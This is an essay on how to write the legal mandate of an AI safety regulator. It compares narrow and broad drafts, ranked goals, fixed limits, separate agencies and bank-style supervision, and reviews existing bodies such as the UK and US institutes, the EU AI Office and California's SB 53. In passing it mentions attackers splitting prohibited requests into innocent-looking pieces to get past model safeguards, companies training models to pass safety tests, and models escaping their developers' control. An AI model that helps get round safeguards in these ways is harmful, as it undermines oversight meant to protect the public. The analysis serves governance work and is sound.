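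Carrigan's two studies are compatible, because his statistical work concerns the average agency, while in the book he questions whether mixed missions explain particular disasters. The statistical study also found that agencies with many programmes struggled largely when they had to support and restrain the same people. The broad draft creates this conflict, since the regulator would have to help frontier companies innovate while stopping them from causing harm. Its duties to protect rights and to contribute to national security conflict much less directly.

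Evidence from other splits is mixed. The US government divided its immigration service in 2003, partly because the same agency was deporting some immigrants and processing applications from others. Government Executive reported that by 2010 the new bureaus had increased enforcement and shortened the wait for many applicants. It also reported that the estimated number of illegal immigrants had fallen, but this coincided with a deep recession, which gave people less reason to come.

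Splitting an agency can also turn an internal disagreement into a dispute between two agencies. Government Executive's *Are Mixed Missions Always Evil?* (2010) gives this as a reason to keep agencies whole, since officials under one chain of command can work out compromises. If one AI agency promised companies a quick route to market and another could block their models, someone with authority over both would have to settle the dispute. A single agency with unranked duties would settle it privately, which might be quicker but would be much harder for outsiders to check.

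### Adding growth to a safety mandate

Britain moved in the opposite direction in 2023, when a new law required its two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, to help the economy grow and compete internationally. Parliament ranked this duty below their existing ones, such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound, so the law is a milder case than the broad draft.

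The new duty affected decisions fairly soon. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed international rules on bank capital by a year, to January 2027. It cited competitiveness and growth, along with uncertainty about what the United States would do. Waiting a year for a major competitor's plans may well have been sensible. But nobody can observe how much the delay reduced safety, so Parliament has no good way to check whether the regulator kept its duties in the right order.

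In June 2025 a House of Lords committee published a review of the growth duty. It complained mainly that the regulators had done too little, criticising their aversion to risk and their slow procedures, and it wanted better measures of progress. People who had feared that the duty would weaken safety could look at the same record and worry about the capital rules. Because the regulators had no target for growth or for safety, they could disappoint both groups and still give each a reasonable answer.

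In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In the statement it adopted in January 2025, the agency says it protects the public by enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

Supporters of the change can use the argument about neglect from the previous section. If slow licensing keeps coal plants open, pollution from those plants kills people whom the NRC's estimates of reactor risk don't count. A regulator judged only on reactor accidents has no reason to consider those deaths. Critics reply that Congress is bringing back the conflict it removed in 1974.

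It will take a long time to settle this from the accident record. To show from experience alone that severe core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, America's 90-odd reactors would have to run for more than 300 years without an accident. But the time the NRC takes to license a reactor will be known within a few years. If Biber is right, the agency will come under more pressure to improve licensing times than safety, because licensing times can be measured sooner.

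### Why unelected regulators need clear goals

So far the case against the broad draft has concerned results. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, questions whether unelected officials should hold so much power. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) notes that all public policy fails badly from time to time. An institution that people accept only while it succeeds will lose that acceptance when it fails, so an institution's design has to fit democratic values.

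Tucker is writing about agencies with real independence, whose leaders have secure jobs, control their own policy instruments and have some say over their budgets. The usual reason for giving them this freedom, as with setting interest rates, is to make a promise credible. But this works only if the promise is definite, because committing to something vague, Tucker writes, is "hardly commitment at all".

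His theory of why officials would keep the promise resembles the reputation model. Officials want the respect of the public and their professional peers, and they earn it by delivering what the legislature asked for. If nobody can tell whether they have delivered, they can't earn respect this way and are freer to pursue their own idea of the public good.

Tucker therefore wants the legislature to set a goal that outsiders can monitor and leave the means to the agency. He contrasts a looser standard for the objective, such as price stability and full employment over the medium to long term, with a rule, such as a stated rate of inflation. The narrow draft sets such a rule. The broad draft is even looser than Tucker's example of a standard, because it has four duties and no period over which to judge them.

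However, the narrow draft has trouble with another of Tucker's tests. Legislators answer to voters for the task they gave the agency, so they need to understand it well enough to explain it. Tucker expects that a member of Congress could explain why low inflation is good, but doubts that one could explain the technical interest rate at the centre of most formulas for monetary policy. A gain of 6 to 10 points on a capability index is hard to explain in the same way. A legislator could explain a duty to prevent mass-casualty attacks in one sentence, but would find it much harder to monitor than the index.

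Tucker doesn't insist on a single figure for every goal. For financial stability, he asks for a standard of resilience that outsiders can monitor, such as how severe a shock the banking system must survive. An AI equivalent might require safeguards on frontier models to withstand a published set of attacks. This standard would be far more specific than the broad draft and wouldn't depend on an index of progress.

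He is pessimistic about getting clear goals from Congress. Writing a precise mandate takes time, and a vague one lets legislators blame the agency when something goes wrong. The broad draft's vagueness might therefore appeal to legislators, but it would also make the agency hard to supervise.

### When the president can dismiss the regulators

Tucker distinguishes independent agencies from those whose leaders the president can dismiss at will, because an elected president answers to voters for agencies of the second kind. Until recently, Congress could choose either kind. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, it could create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty.

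The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case that arose after President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A 6–3 majority held that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency and suing in the government's name.

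An AI regulator would probably do at least one of these. Sunstein wants his proposed AI commission to be independent, but thinks Congress probably lacks the authority to make it so. The same limit probably applies to the NRC, which Congress set up as an independent agency. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices listed the NRC among the agencies whose heads the president could now dismiss without cause. Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

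The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud that predated her appointment. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the governors' protection from dismissal and let Cook stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains that a president must give governors notice and a hearing before dismissing them.

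The majority based the Fed's exception on history. The country's first national banks, from 1791 onwards, were largely free of presidential control, and the Court thought the Fed continued that tradition. It did not rely on the clarity of the Fed's mandate. That argument would have been weak, because Congress gave the Fed two main goals without ranking them. So a legislator who gave an AI regulator a single, precise target could not expect the Court to protect its members in return, since the regulator would still have no precedent like the early national banks.

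The exception for the Fed may not last. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension". She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. If the Court resolved the tension by dropping the exception, the Fed would lose its protection and an AI regulator would gain nothing.

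These rulings weaken Tucker's argument for a narrow mandate in the United States. If a president can replace the commissioners before an election, a target does much less to make the government's promise credible. The rulings also answer part of the democratic objection to a broad mandate. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that when a president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame and can remove him. On that view, the president can decide how to rank the broad draft's duties, and voters can judge the result.

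But voters choose a president for many reasons, and few are likely to vote on how an AI regulator ranks its duties. Under the broad draft, one president could turn the agency towards security and the next towards innovation without any change in the law. Under the narrow draft, a president who wanted faster progress would have to change the law or let the published gain go above 10 points. He could still dismiss anyone who objected, so a clear target could no longer do much to prevent interference, but it would make interference easier for the public to see.

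Congress has other ways to make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. If three of five members usually belong to the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. The same rule would also let two members block an emergency order against a dangerous model. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, but no court could enforce the promise.

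None of this binds other countries. The British Parliament can still give a regulator independence in return for pursuing a goal that outsiders can monitor, as it did with the Bank of England.

Even in the United States, Congress might be able to give protection from dismissal to the people who test models and publish the results, provided that a separate agency acts on those results. In *Slaughter*, the Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The courts have not decided whether a testing office would qualify for this protection. This matters a great deal for a regulator with a numerical target, because a president who could dismiss the people calculating the score could meet the target more easily.

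## Ways to combine a main goal with other duties

The narrow draft leaves out most harms, and the broad draft lets the regulator decide which harms come first. A legislature can reduce both problems by giving the regulator one main goal and stating how much its other duties count. Existing laws do this in several ways, from strictly ranking the duties to only requiring the regulator to consider other matters. A legislature can also create a separate body for each goal.

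### Ranked mandates

Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) makes price stability the "primary objective" of the European Central Bank and the national central banks. "Without prejudice" to that objective, they must support the Union's general economic policies. The *Bank of England Act 1998* instead uses the phrase "subject to that". Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, note that the British government first proposed the European wording and never fully explained the change. The office that drafts government bills lists both phrases as potentially vague. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor at the time, later wrote that he had wanted equal goals for inflation and employment, but lawyers told him that two primary objectives would be too difficult legally.

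Salib and Ghazaleh explain the ranking with a simplified choice between two measures. If one would maintain price stability better, the Bank should choose it. If both would do so equally well, it should choose the one that better supports the government's economic policy.

Under a strict ranking of goals, the second goal rarely matters if the regulator can always do a little better on the first. Suppose an AI regulator must put minimising the risk of a mass-casualty attack ahead of reducing discrimination, and can impose one of two rules. Rule A cuts the risk by 50% and does nothing about discrimination. Rule B cuts the risk by 49% and halves discrimination. The regulator has to choose A. If its main duty is instead to cut the risk by at least 40%, both rules are good enough and it should choose B. So a drafter who wants the second goal to count should specify how much progress on the first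 is enough.

The drafter should also say whether the agency may act for the second goal alone. Salib and Ghazaleh think the Bank of England may, if it uses its monetary policy tools and doesn't put price stability at risk. Parliament chose tighter wording for the Prudential Regulation Authority, whose secondary duty to promote competition applies only when it is already acting to advance its main objectives. With similar wording, an AI regulator could pick the less discriminatory of two rules against biological attacks, but it couldn't investigate a hiring system solely for discrimination.

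A goal ranked second can still strongly affect decisions. In August 2013, when British unemployment was high, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee said it did not intend to raise interest rates at least until unemployment fell to 7%. It attached "knockouts" that would end this guidance, for example if the Committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, or if low rates posed a threat to financial stability that regulators couldn't contain. Unemployment reached 7% within a year, about two years sooner than the Bank had forecast, so the Committee soon had to replace the guidance. An AI regulator that attached a number to a secondary goal might have to revise it just as quickly.

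Someone also has to say what the secondary duties mean. The European Central Bank's include equality between men and women and protecting the environment, but elected politicians have no formal procedure for saying which matter most. In Britain, the Treasury specifies the government's economic policy for the Bank of England every year, but its instructions can also be vague. In 2021 it added the transition to net zero carbon emissions. The Bank changed which companies' bonds it bought, but a senior official remarked that "'achieve net zero' does not tell our staff which bonds to trade".

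### A main goal within fixed limits

A legislature can let an agency pursue its main goal freely as long as it stays within a stated limit on some other harm. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are "not likely to jeopardize the continued existence" of any endangered species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this to the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The Court stopped the dam, which was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million, because the law made no allowance for cost.

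Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress exempted it directly in 1979. A fixed limit protects the secondary interest more firmly than a ranking does, but a drafter should decide in advance who can lift the limit, or legislators will improvise when it becomes expensive.

The limit on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is softer. The Committee's main duties don't require or authorise it to do anything that would, "in its opinion", be likely to significantly harm the financial sector's capacity to contribute to long-term growth. Because the Committee judges this for itself, outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach. An AI law could set a firmer limit where a measure exists, for example on the gap between black and white applicants' success rates in audits of hiring systems. It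 couldn't do this for people's gradual loss of influence over institutions, because nobody knows how to measure that.

### Stated weights

Congress set weights for the four parts of a doctor's score in a 2015 law on paying doctors under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Quality of care and cost now each make up 30%, the use of electronic records 25%, and efforts to improve 15%. In 2018 Congress's advisers on Medicare recommended abolishing the scheme, partly because doctors could choose which quality measures to report, which made their scores hard to compare.

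Weights also don't set priorities on their own, because priorities depend on how each part of the score is scaled. Suppose a regulator's score is 70% protection from attacks and 30% protection from discrimination. A month of staff time could add 2 points to the first part or 6 to the second. Spending it on attacks would raise the total by 1.4 points, and spending it on discrimination would raise it by 1.8, so the regulator would start with discrimination. If the drafter had scaled the discrimination score so that the same work added only 3 points, that work would raise the total by 0.9, and the regulator would start with attacks. A legislature that debated the weights but left the scales to technicians would therefore leave them part of the decision about priorities.

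### Duties to have regard

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to have regard to "the desirability of promoting economic growth". Under either duty, the authority must consider the matter properly and be able to show that it did, but the duty doesn't require a particular result.

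Such a duty can still have consequences. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using facial recognition in public without doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. If the force had checked, found some bias and explained why it was going ahead, it might have satisfied this duty, though other parts of equality law might still have prevented it from using the software.

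A duty to have regard is therefore useful against harms that an agency might otherwise never consider, but it offers little protection when the agency knows about a harm and has a strong reason to accept it. A long list of matters to consider also gives companies more grounds for a lawsuit, because a regulator with fifteen of them will eventually overlook one.

### One goal for each body, and Tinbergen's rule

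Sweden's central bank struggled to control both inflation and household debt with one interest rate. Tinbergen's rule, which explains why, is really about equations and unknowns. Suppose an AI regulator wants to prevent 40 serious misuse incidents and 3,000 wrongful automated decisions a year. It can require *w* weeks of testing before a model's release and carry out *a* audits of systems already in use. With invented effects, it needs:

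5w + 0.1a = 40 (misuse incidents prevented)

100w + 24a = 3,000 (wrongful decisions prevented)

If the regulator can only require testing, it must require 8 weeks to meet the first target exactly and 30 weeks to meet the second, so it can't meet both. If it can also carry out audits, it can meet both targets exactly with 6 weeks of testing and 100 audits.

The instruments must also be independent, meaning they affect the two targets in different proportions. If each audit prevented 0.1 incidents and 2 wrongful decisions, audits would affect the targets in the same proportions as testing, and no combination of audits and testing would meet both targets exactly.

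The rule is less strict if exceeding a target does no harm. Thirty weeks of testing would prevent 150 incidents and 3,000 wrongful decisions, which meets or exceeds both targets. But companies and their customers would wait five times as long as necessary.

Tinbergen's rule is about the number of instruments, so a single agency with two instruments satisfies it. If a legislature prefers two agencies, it has to assign an instrument to each. The economist Robert Mundell showed in 1962 that each instrument should go to the target on which it has relatively more effect. In the example, a testing office responsible for misuse would begin by requiring 8 weeks of testing. That would prevent 800 wrongful decisions, so an audit office responsible for preventing the rest would carry out about 92 audits. The testing office could then cut its requirement to 6.2 weeks, and after a few more adjustments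 the two would settle at 6 weeks and 100 audits. If the legislature swapped their goals, the testing office would require 30 weeks of testing and the audit office would have nothing left to do.

Separate bodies have a clear advantage in that neither can blame poor results on the other's duties. But both can miss a harm. In 2010 two Iowa companies recalled around 550 million eggs after a salmonella outbreak that made almost 2,000 people ill. Staff from the US Department of Agriculture had been at the farms grading eggs for quality, but the Food and Drug Administration was responsible for the safety of whole eggs and had not inspected the farms.

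Two bodies can also work against each other. Britain's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) might want low interest rates when the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is worried about debt. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, calls the FPC's tools, such as capital rules for banks, the "first line of defence" against financial risks. If they aren't enough, the MPC may let inflation depart from its target for a while. The Governor and two deputy governors sit on both committees, and each committee is supposed to record how it took account of the other's decisions.

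The table shows how each form of mandate would affect an AI regulator with one spare team. The team could retest a model for biological risks, which would serve the main goal, or investigate a hiring system that seems to reject black applicants unfairly.

| Form of mandate | If the regulator is missing its main target | If it is meeting its main target |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Retest the model | Investigate, if the law allows action for the second goal alone |
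| Fixed limit on discrimination | Investigate if discrimination is over the limit, otherwise retest | The same |
| Stated weights | Do whichever adds more to the weighted score | The same |
| Duty to have regard | Retest, after considering discrimination | Do either, after considering discrimination |
| Separate bodies | Retest, while another body decides whether to investigate | The same |

### Protecting harms that have no number

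Legislators can reserve money for work that an agency would otherwise neglect. A 1993 law required the US National Institutes of Health to spend at least 5% of its budget for human genome research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. Critics complained that the programme produced plenty of scholarship but had no reliable way to influence policy, so reserving money may not be enough.

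A reserve can avert more harm overall even if the drafter doesn't know how much good the extra work will do. In the earlier example of an agency with 10 units of effort, moving 2 units to the unmeasured harm averted more total harm whether the weight on that harm was 8 or 2, and would do so at any weight above about 1.4. This assumes the staff know how to do something useful with their first hours on that harm.

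Random audits can reveal harms that nobody has reported. The IRS has long audited a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, because its ordinary audits concentrate on people it already suspects. An AI regulator could check 200 randomly chosen decisions by automated benefits systems. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small change from one year to the next.

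An open complaint channel is cheaper than audits and can pick up harms no auditor thought to look for. A public inquiry reported in 2013 that managers at Stafford Hospital in England had concentrated on targets and finances while some patients went without food, water or washing. Relatives had complained, but the people in charge took too little notice. An agency should therefore publish the number of complaints it receives and its replies. Complaints will still miss many AI harms, because someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that software made the decision.

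For harms that produce few complaints, the agency could publish a register. Each entry would describe the harm, the evidence for it, and the study most likely to produce a measure of it, with a completion date for the study. The US Government Accountability Office keeps a similar list of vulnerable government programmes, the High-Risk List, which it updates every two years. A register can't make an agency act, but legislators can use it to question delays, such as a study that has been listed as planned for four years.

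Another body can also measure the regulator's performance. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator without criticising itself. The Department of Transportation may reject the board's recommendations but has to reply within 90 days.

### Supervision by expert judgement

Someone has to interpret the evidence that all of these safeguards produce. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes that governments supervise AI companies roughly as they supervise banks. A supervisor can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. It can use its judgement to offer informal advice, delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The law would require companies to accept supervision before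 doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

The main advantage is that supervisors can investigate evidence that no test would detect. They might notice that a company is using an unreleased model to build its successor, or that a safety team has lost most of its staff. It is also harder for a company to prepare for every question an experienced supervisor might ask than for a published test.

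Wills admits that this has drawbacks. Supervisors with so much discretion may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know what they have to do to comply. Supervisors may also hold back useful products, or become too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher salaries (a mild form of regulatory capture). Hackers would have a reason to attack an agency that held several companies' secrets. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says governments should use supervision only where no other approach can meet the objective, supervision could succeed, and the objective is important enough to justify the risks of discretion.

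Regulators can reduce the risk of capture by rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Comparing companies also helps them spot risks that no single company creates, which bank supervisors overlooked before 2008. The cost is limited because so few companies are at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. The same staffing at three to six AI companies would take 45 to 120 people.

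Supervision addresses some unmeasured harms better than others. Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators, because a growing list of duties would dilute their attention. On this view, supervision would help with a dangerous ability that the tests miss, but it wouldn't do much about unfair hiring systems or dependence on chatbots. Adding those to the supervisors' work would bring back some of the broad draft's problems, and the decisions would involve more discretion and be less public.

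### Changing, missing and suspending the target

A regulator that sets its own target could always change it to one it would meet. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, but it has to publish any change and put it before Parliament. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank set their own targets, and one former member of Britain's Monetary Policy Committee has suggested letting the Bank of England do the same, arguing that this would show the government was serious about stable prices. An AI regulator has a shorter record to justify trusting it with that choice, and ministers would be under pressure from companies. The mandate could therefore let a minister change the target but require an independent office to publish how the past year's results would have measured against the new one.

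If the regulator misses its target, its head should write a public letter like the Bank of England Governor's, and should also explain whether the fault lay in the models, the safeguards or the tests. The minister's reply matters too, because a minister who accepts the regulator's plan shares some responsibility for it. Salib and Ghazaleh note that the Chancellor can use the reply to say that the Bank plans to bring inflation down too quickly or too slowly.

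The agency should also report on duties that have no target. In a letter to the Chancellor, the Bank of England (2025) gave examples of how the Financial Policy Committee had supported its secondary objective, and described the committee's work on the supply of finance to fast-growing firms. Such a yearly report makes it awkward for the agency to ignore a duty entirely. But the agency picks its own examples, so readers learn more about what it did than whether it did enough.

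Britain also allows the government to suspend the Bank of England's monetary policy objectives. The Treasury may give the Bank orders if "extreme economic circumstances" and the public interest require it. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and can't last longer than three months. No government has used this power. When Parliament debated it, a minister thought the Gulf War might have qualified but Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have.

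For an AI regulator, the British power would need to be changed so that an order suspends only the numerical target. The Bank has no legal duty to pursue price stability while an order is in force. An AI regulator might need to suspend its target because, for example, someone had leaked the test questions and made the results meaningless, but it should still have a duty to prevent attacks.

Routine reviews have to be more frequent than in monetary policy. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 70% between quarterly reviews, eightfold between yearly reviews, and more than 30,000-fold during a five-year agreement like Canada's. But a target that changed four times a year would be little use as a promise. A legislature can avoid this problem by fixing the objective in law, letting a minister review the numerical target each year, and letting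 technical staff update the tests every quarter. When the tests change, the staff should temporarily run the old and new versions side by side, so that nobody mistakes the effect of an easier test for an improvement in safety.

### Signs that a mandate is failing

Results that cluster just inside a limit deserve a closer look. Suppose the law allows a score of up to 100 on a misuse test, and 18 models score between 96 and 100 while only 2 score between 101 and 105. If a model near the limit were equally likely to be on either side, a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 5,000 times. The companies may have improved their safeguards until the models passed, which is the law's purpose. Testers can check by using new questions. Some scores will rise slightly by chance, but if most jump well over the limit, the companies probably trained for the test.

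Officials can also make the figures look better by reclassifying cases. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police forces in England and Wales failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. Statisticians were already suspicious because recorded crime was falling faster than crime as measured by a large public survey. In AI, a company might describe a new model as an "update", or a regulator might attribute an attack to the user and leave it out of the count. An outside body could check for this by classifying a random sample of cases itself.

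The survey was useful because the police didn't run it and could improve its results only by reducing crime. An AI regulator could compare its test results with insurers' claims for cyberattacks. If the models look safer every year while claims rise, the tests may be flawed. But claims could also rise because criminals are using foreign models or more companies are buying insurance, so the regulator should have to investigate before anyone calls the mandate a failure.

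Neglect of the other duties often appears in staffing before it appears in results. If a third of the posts on unmeasured harms are empty while the testing team is full, or if ambitious staff keep asking to move to the testing team, staff have probably noticed which work their managers reward. A reserved budget can hide this if managers relabel ordinary testing as work on other harms, so an auditor should check what staff worked on as well as how much the agency spent.

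### A combined draft

The following mandate for an AI agency is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and a real law would need definitions.

> 1. The agency's primary objective is to protect the public from mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI. It meets its target as long as no publicly available frontier model gives prohibited help in more than 2% of the day-long attempts in the Testing Office's misuse tests.
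> 2. Subject to that, the agency must reduce other serious harms from AI, and may act for this purpose even when the primary objective is not at stake.
> 3. It must take into account the benefits lost by delaying useful models.
> 4. It must spend at least 20% of its budget on harms that have no target, and publish a register of those harms.
> 5. A minister may change the 2% figure once a year. The Testing Office, which is independent of the agency, must review its tests every three months.
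> 6. The head of the agency must write publicly to the minister if any model exceeds the figure in clause 1, or if complaints about a harm on the register double within a year.

The draft combines a ranking with a duty to have regard and a reserve. The target sets no minimum, because a model can't give terrorists too little help. Each attempt lasts a whole day because real attackers keep trying. If an attempt were a single request, a model could give prohibited help on 2% of requests and still meet the target, but someone who made 50 independent requests would have a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

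The weakest part is how well the tests represent actual attacks. A model might refuse nearly all prohibited requests in the tests but help a skilled attacker who split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The Testing Office could add such cases at its next review, but until then the agency would meet its target while the danger grew.

Clause 6 could also produce pointless letters. If a rare harm leads to an average of four complaints a year, there is about a 5% chance each year of eight or more through luck alone. With twenty such harms on the register, about one would reach that number each year. A minimum number of complaints, perhaps 50, would prevent most of these letters.

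### When complaints double but the target is met

Suppose that in the agency's second year, the worst result for any model is 1.4%, within the 2% limit, but complaints that companion chatbots have damaged people's mental health rise from 400 to 800. This harm is on the register but has no target.

The narrow draft would not require the regulator to act on the complaints, and the broad draft would leave that choice to the regulator's director. The combined draft would require the director to write to the minister and the regulator to find out what happened.

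The number of people using these chatbots has also risen, from 10 million to 16 million, so complaints per million users have gone up by only a quarter, from 40 to 50. A newspaper story about the complaint form could have caused that increase, so a sceptical minister might reasonably want better evidence before restricting a popular product.

The agency has used part of its reserve to survey 1,000 randomly chosen users each year. The share who report serious harm has risen from 4% to 7%. The rise is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1 to 5 percentage points. Applied to all users, these shares suggest that the number of people who would report serious harm in the survey may have nearly tripled, from 400,000 to 1.12 million, while complaints doubled.

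Like the earlier study of ChatGPT users, the survey doesn't show that the chatbots caused the harm. To test whether they did, the agency could require the companies to run a trial in which randomly chosen volunteers have a daily time limit. Clause 2 allows this even though the trial does nothing to prevent attacks. The agency has at least £10 million of its £50 million budget for harms without a target, and it can spend more because it is meeting its main target.

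If the misuse result then rises to 2.3%, the agency has to put the rest of its staff and money into bringing it down. The trial can continue with staff and money from the reserve. Some legislators will think it absurd to study chatbots when a model has become more useful to terrorists, and in a real emergency they might be right. A drafter could let the legislature vote to release the reserve for 28 days, and require another vote for any extension.

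If the trial shows that time limits help, the agency can require them. The legislature could also turn the survey result into a second target, such as keeping the share of users who report serious harm below 5%. The companies would then have a reason to influence the answers, perhaps by showing users cheerful messages just before the survey. A separate body would therefore have to choose the sample and keep the dates secret.

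## Judging the mandates of existing and proposed AI safety bodies

No AI safety body yet works under a mandate like the combined draft, but readers can judge the mandate of any existing body, or any body proposed in 2026, by asking five questions. What must the body achieve? Does a number define success? Which harms fall outside its work? Which duty comes first when two conflict? Who outside the body checks the results?

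Few of the answers are in a statute. Many come from press releases, company policy papers or essays, so a minister or an executive could change them within a day.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. In February 2025 ministers changed its purpose with an announcement. They renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priority became serious security risks, such as the use of AI to build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud.

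Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the Institute's main job was to protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, worried that the change would leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He was only partly right about bias, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law and the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate how companies use personal data in automated decisions. But neither routinely tests frontier models before release. If training made a model biased, these regulators would probably find the problem one product at a time, after people had already lost jobs or loans.

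The Institute has no numerical target and no power to block a model. It never has to decide whether a safeguard is worth delaying a product, so, unlike a regulator, it does not need to rank its duties.

The US AI Safety Institute went through a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to test AI for demonstrable risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to support American innovation, compare American models with foreign ones, and guard against foreign rules that burden American companies.

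These duties combine promotion with protection, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. The conflict matters less while companies submit their models voluntarily, because the worst an overly friendly CAISI could do is give a dangerous model a favorable report. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a White House order of June 2026 kept submission voluntary.

The FRONTIER bill in Congress would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary would then decide whether to stop companies that the same department is trying to help. A drafter who kept both jobs in one department would at least need to rank safety above helping companies.

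The government has already restricted models without any AI mandate. The journalists Eastland and Cook reported in July 2026 that export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and that OpenAI had made significant changes to another at the government's request. Both companies called the moves excessive for the problems officials had found. No law set out how dangerous a model had to be to justify restrictions, so nobody could show that either side was wrong.

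### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's stated purposes are close to those in the broad draft. They are to improve the European market, promote the use of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

Article 1 calls for a "high level" of protection but doesn't quantify it or clearly rank the purposes. Suppose a new model writes unusually persuasive political messages in every European language. The Office could cite Article 1 to justify either restricting the model to protect democracy or allowing it because small parties and businesses would benefit.

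In practice, the Office's work on frontier models is narrower. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They have more freedom to decide which of these other risks matter, so a company could run hundreds of hacking tests and write only two pages on discrimination.

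That gap would be smaller than it seems, because the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. National authorities will do most of the enforcement once those rules apply, so they will be responsible for dealing with discrimination in hiring. No body is obviously responsible for preventing slow damage to democratic institutions, although the Act lists democracy among its concerns.

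The Office has real powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by August 2028, although the Office is one of the Commission's own departments.

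### How state laws define a catastrophe

Congress has passed no equivalent law, but California, New York and Illinois have, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws concern transparency, companies' safety plans and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world.

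California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

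An engineered virus that killed 60 people would clearly qualify. A companion chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year probably would not, because each death would be a separate incident. If a benefits system wrongly refused $5,000 to each of 300,000 people, they would lose $1.5 billion, but not in any of the ways the law lists. Ten AI-run cyberattacks that did $200 million of damage each would not qualify either, unless a court treated them as one incident.

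The definition gives a number for the size of the harm but none for its probability. A company must publish its approach to risks of this size, but the law doesn't set the yearly probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The illustrative risk limit in an earlier section needed both numbers.

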